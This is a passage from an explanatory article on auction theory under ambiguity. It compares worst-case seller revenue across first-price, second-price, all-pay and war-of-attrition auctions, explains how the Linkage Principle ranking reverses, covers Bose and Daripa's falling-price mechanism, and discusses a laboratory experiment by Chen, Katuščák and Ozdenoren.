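The middle two have no fixed order. If the distribution function of values is θ^1.5, which makes high values more likely, the worst case over the Kullback-Leibler ball is about 0.35 for the second-price auction and 0.34 for the all-pay auction. Under contamination of the joint distribution, all four auctions have the same worst case, 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.300, because the seller fears that both values are close to zero, where every auction earns almost nothing.

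The seller could do better than with any of these auctions by insuring themselves, using a method from Bose and colleagues. Let T(θ) be the expected payment, under P, of a bidder with value θ. Each bidder pays their own T, minus the rival's T, plus the average of T. The two payments always add up to twice the average, which is exactly 1/3 here. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, the first bidder gets the object and pays 0.362, and the second receives 0.028. Bidders who believe P have the same incentives as before. But this auction again requires the seller to know what the bidders believe, which is why Baik and Hwang compare the ordinary ones.

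### Why the ranking reverses the Linkage Principle

The best-known ranking of these auctions is the opposite. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber derived it in a 1982 paper, and Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended it to the all-pay auction and the war of attrition in 1997. Nobody in their model faces ambiguity, and bidders have affiliated values, which roughly means that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. The second-price auction then has higher expected revenue than the first-price auction, and the war of attrition has higher expected revenue than either the second-price or the all-pay auction.

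The reason is the Linkage Principle, which concerns how a winner's expected payment depends on their actual value when their bid is held fixed. In a first-price auction the winner pays their bid whatever their value, but in a second-price auction the expected payment rises with the winner's value, because a bidder with a high value expects a strong rival and hence a high price. The stronger this link, the less a bidder can profit from having a high value, and the more the seller collects.

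Both results therefore depend on how closely payments follow the rival's value. With affiliated values, a payment that rises with the rival's value also rises with the bidder's own, which helps the seller. A seller with an ambiguity set fears weak rivals, and the same payment is low when the rival is weak, which is more likely under the worst-case belief. Baik and Hwang prove that, among these four auctions, their single-crossing condition favours auction A over auction B exactly when the Linkage Principle favours B over A.

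With both ambiguity and affiliation (bidders' values tending to move together), either the first-price or the second-price auction can have the higher worst-case revenue. Baik and Hwang illustrate this with a Kullback-Leibler ball, varying its radius and the strength of the affiliation. The first-price auction does better when the effect of ambiguity is stronger, and the second-price auction does better when the effect of affiliation is stronger.

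### Ambiguity on both sides

The argument for averaging payments does not apply to a seller with an ambiguity set. Averaging keeps the seller's expected revenue constant under P but may lower it under other beliefs, and Baik and Hwang leave open which auction is best in their restricted classes. Bose and colleagues' result for unrestricted auctions still holds whenever the seller's set lies inside the bidders' set, including when the two are identical.

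Comparisons of particular auctions are more robust. If both sides hold rearrangement-invariant sets and the values are independent draws from one distribution under P, the first-price auction still does at least as well as the second-price and all-pay auctions. The all-pay auction also does at least as well as the war of attrition, if the latter has an equilibrium. No one has ranked the second-price auction against the war of attrition, because bids in the latter have no explicit formula.

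These results also assume private values. Baik and Hwang cite 2019 work by Laohakunakorn, Levy and Razin in which the object is worth the same to both bidders and the ambiguity is about how values and signals are related. The best auction in that setting insures bidders only partly.

### Auctions with falling prices

The auctions discussed so far take place in one step. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until a bidder accepts it. Without ambiguity, this is equivalent to a first-price auction, since a bidder only has to choose the price at which to accept. A bidder who updates an ambiguity set as the price falls may want to change that price, for the reasons given in the previous section.

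Bose and Daripa (2009), in *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity*, show that a seller can exploit this to take almost all the surplus. The seller announces a list of prices that fall in small steps. At each price, the seller approaches the two bidders one at a time, secretly and in random order. A bidder who accepts gets the object for certain.

Suppose the contamination weight is 0.2, the price is 0.945 and the next price will be 0.940. A bidder with value 0.97 gains 0.025 by accepting now. Waiting would gain them 0.030 if the object were still available, but in the worst case the rival takes it first with probability at least 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.8 × 0.030 = 0.024, so the bidder accepts. Halving the price step would roughly halve the extra gain from waiting, but would not reduce the 0.2 probability of losing the object.

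In Bose and Daripa's example with these prices, no buyer keeps more than 0.05. In the best one-step auction, a bidder with value 1 would keep about 0.32. But the steps are so small that, by their formula, the price takes about 430 of them to reach 0.1, and the model includes no penalty for delay.

The bidders foresee all this and still accept early. They would prefer to commit in advance to waiting for a lower price, but cannot. Auction theorists normally study only one-step auctions because of the revelation principle, which says that any outcome of a more complicated procedure can also be achieved in one step. The principle fails for these bidders, so the earlier results that full insurance is best hold only among one-step auctions.

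Bose and Daripa's bidders apply the same weight of 0.2 afresh at every price. Updating the original contamination set prior by prior would make the weight rise as the price falls, which would make waiting even less attractive. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same result. Small changes in the procedure matter more. If the seller made each offer to both bidders at once and picked a winner at random when both accepted, a bidder who accepted would no longer be certain to win, and the bidders would keep more of the surplus.

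The contamination model helps the seller because it allows a large probability that a rival is in the narrow range that would accept at the next price. Bose and Daripa show that some smaller sets of contaminating distributions also work, but that a finite set does not. A Kullback-Leibler ball should work too, although they do not consider it. The highest probability it allows for a narrow range shrinks with the range, but much more slowly than the price step. The argument would fail under a cap on the likelihood ratio, since the risk of waiting would then shrink as fast as the gain.

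### A laboratory test

In *Sealed bid auctions with ambiguity*, Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren (2007) ran first-price and second-price auctions with 160 participants in groups of eight, who bid against each other in pairs for 30 rounds. Each bidder's value came from either a low or a high distribution. The researchers told participants in only half of the sessions that the low distribution had a probability of 0.7.

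A maxmin bidder who does not know this probability fears a strong rival, and should bid more in the first-price auction than one who knows it, but participants who did not know it bid less. The difference was significant in the first five rounds (p = 0.012) but not over all thirty (p = 0.133), perhaps because people learned about the distribution as they played. In second-price auctions, ambiguity had no significant effect on bids, as the theory predicts, though people tended to bid more than their values.

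Chen and colleagues interpret the lower bids as a taste for ambiguity, but this depends on an assumption about which probabilities the participants had in mind. The paper also suggests that pessimists may expect low values for themselves and, reasoning that the rival is in the same position, mistakenly expect a weak rival too. They would then bid less even without a taste for ambiguity.

Average revenue over all rounds was higher in the first-price auction both with ambiguity (0.42 against 0.34) and without it (0.44 against 0.35). This ranking matches Baik and Hwang's, but the gap was no larger when the probability was unknown, so ambiguity cannot be the main cause. Risk aversion, which also raises first-price bids, is a more likely cause.

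The participants' uncertainty concerned a single number, so their sets need not have resembled a divergence ball. An experiment could still distinguish the balls by their predictions. As η grows, first-price bids should stay the same under the contamination model and rise under total variation or Kullback-Leibler. None of the three predicts the lower bids that Chen and colleagues observed.
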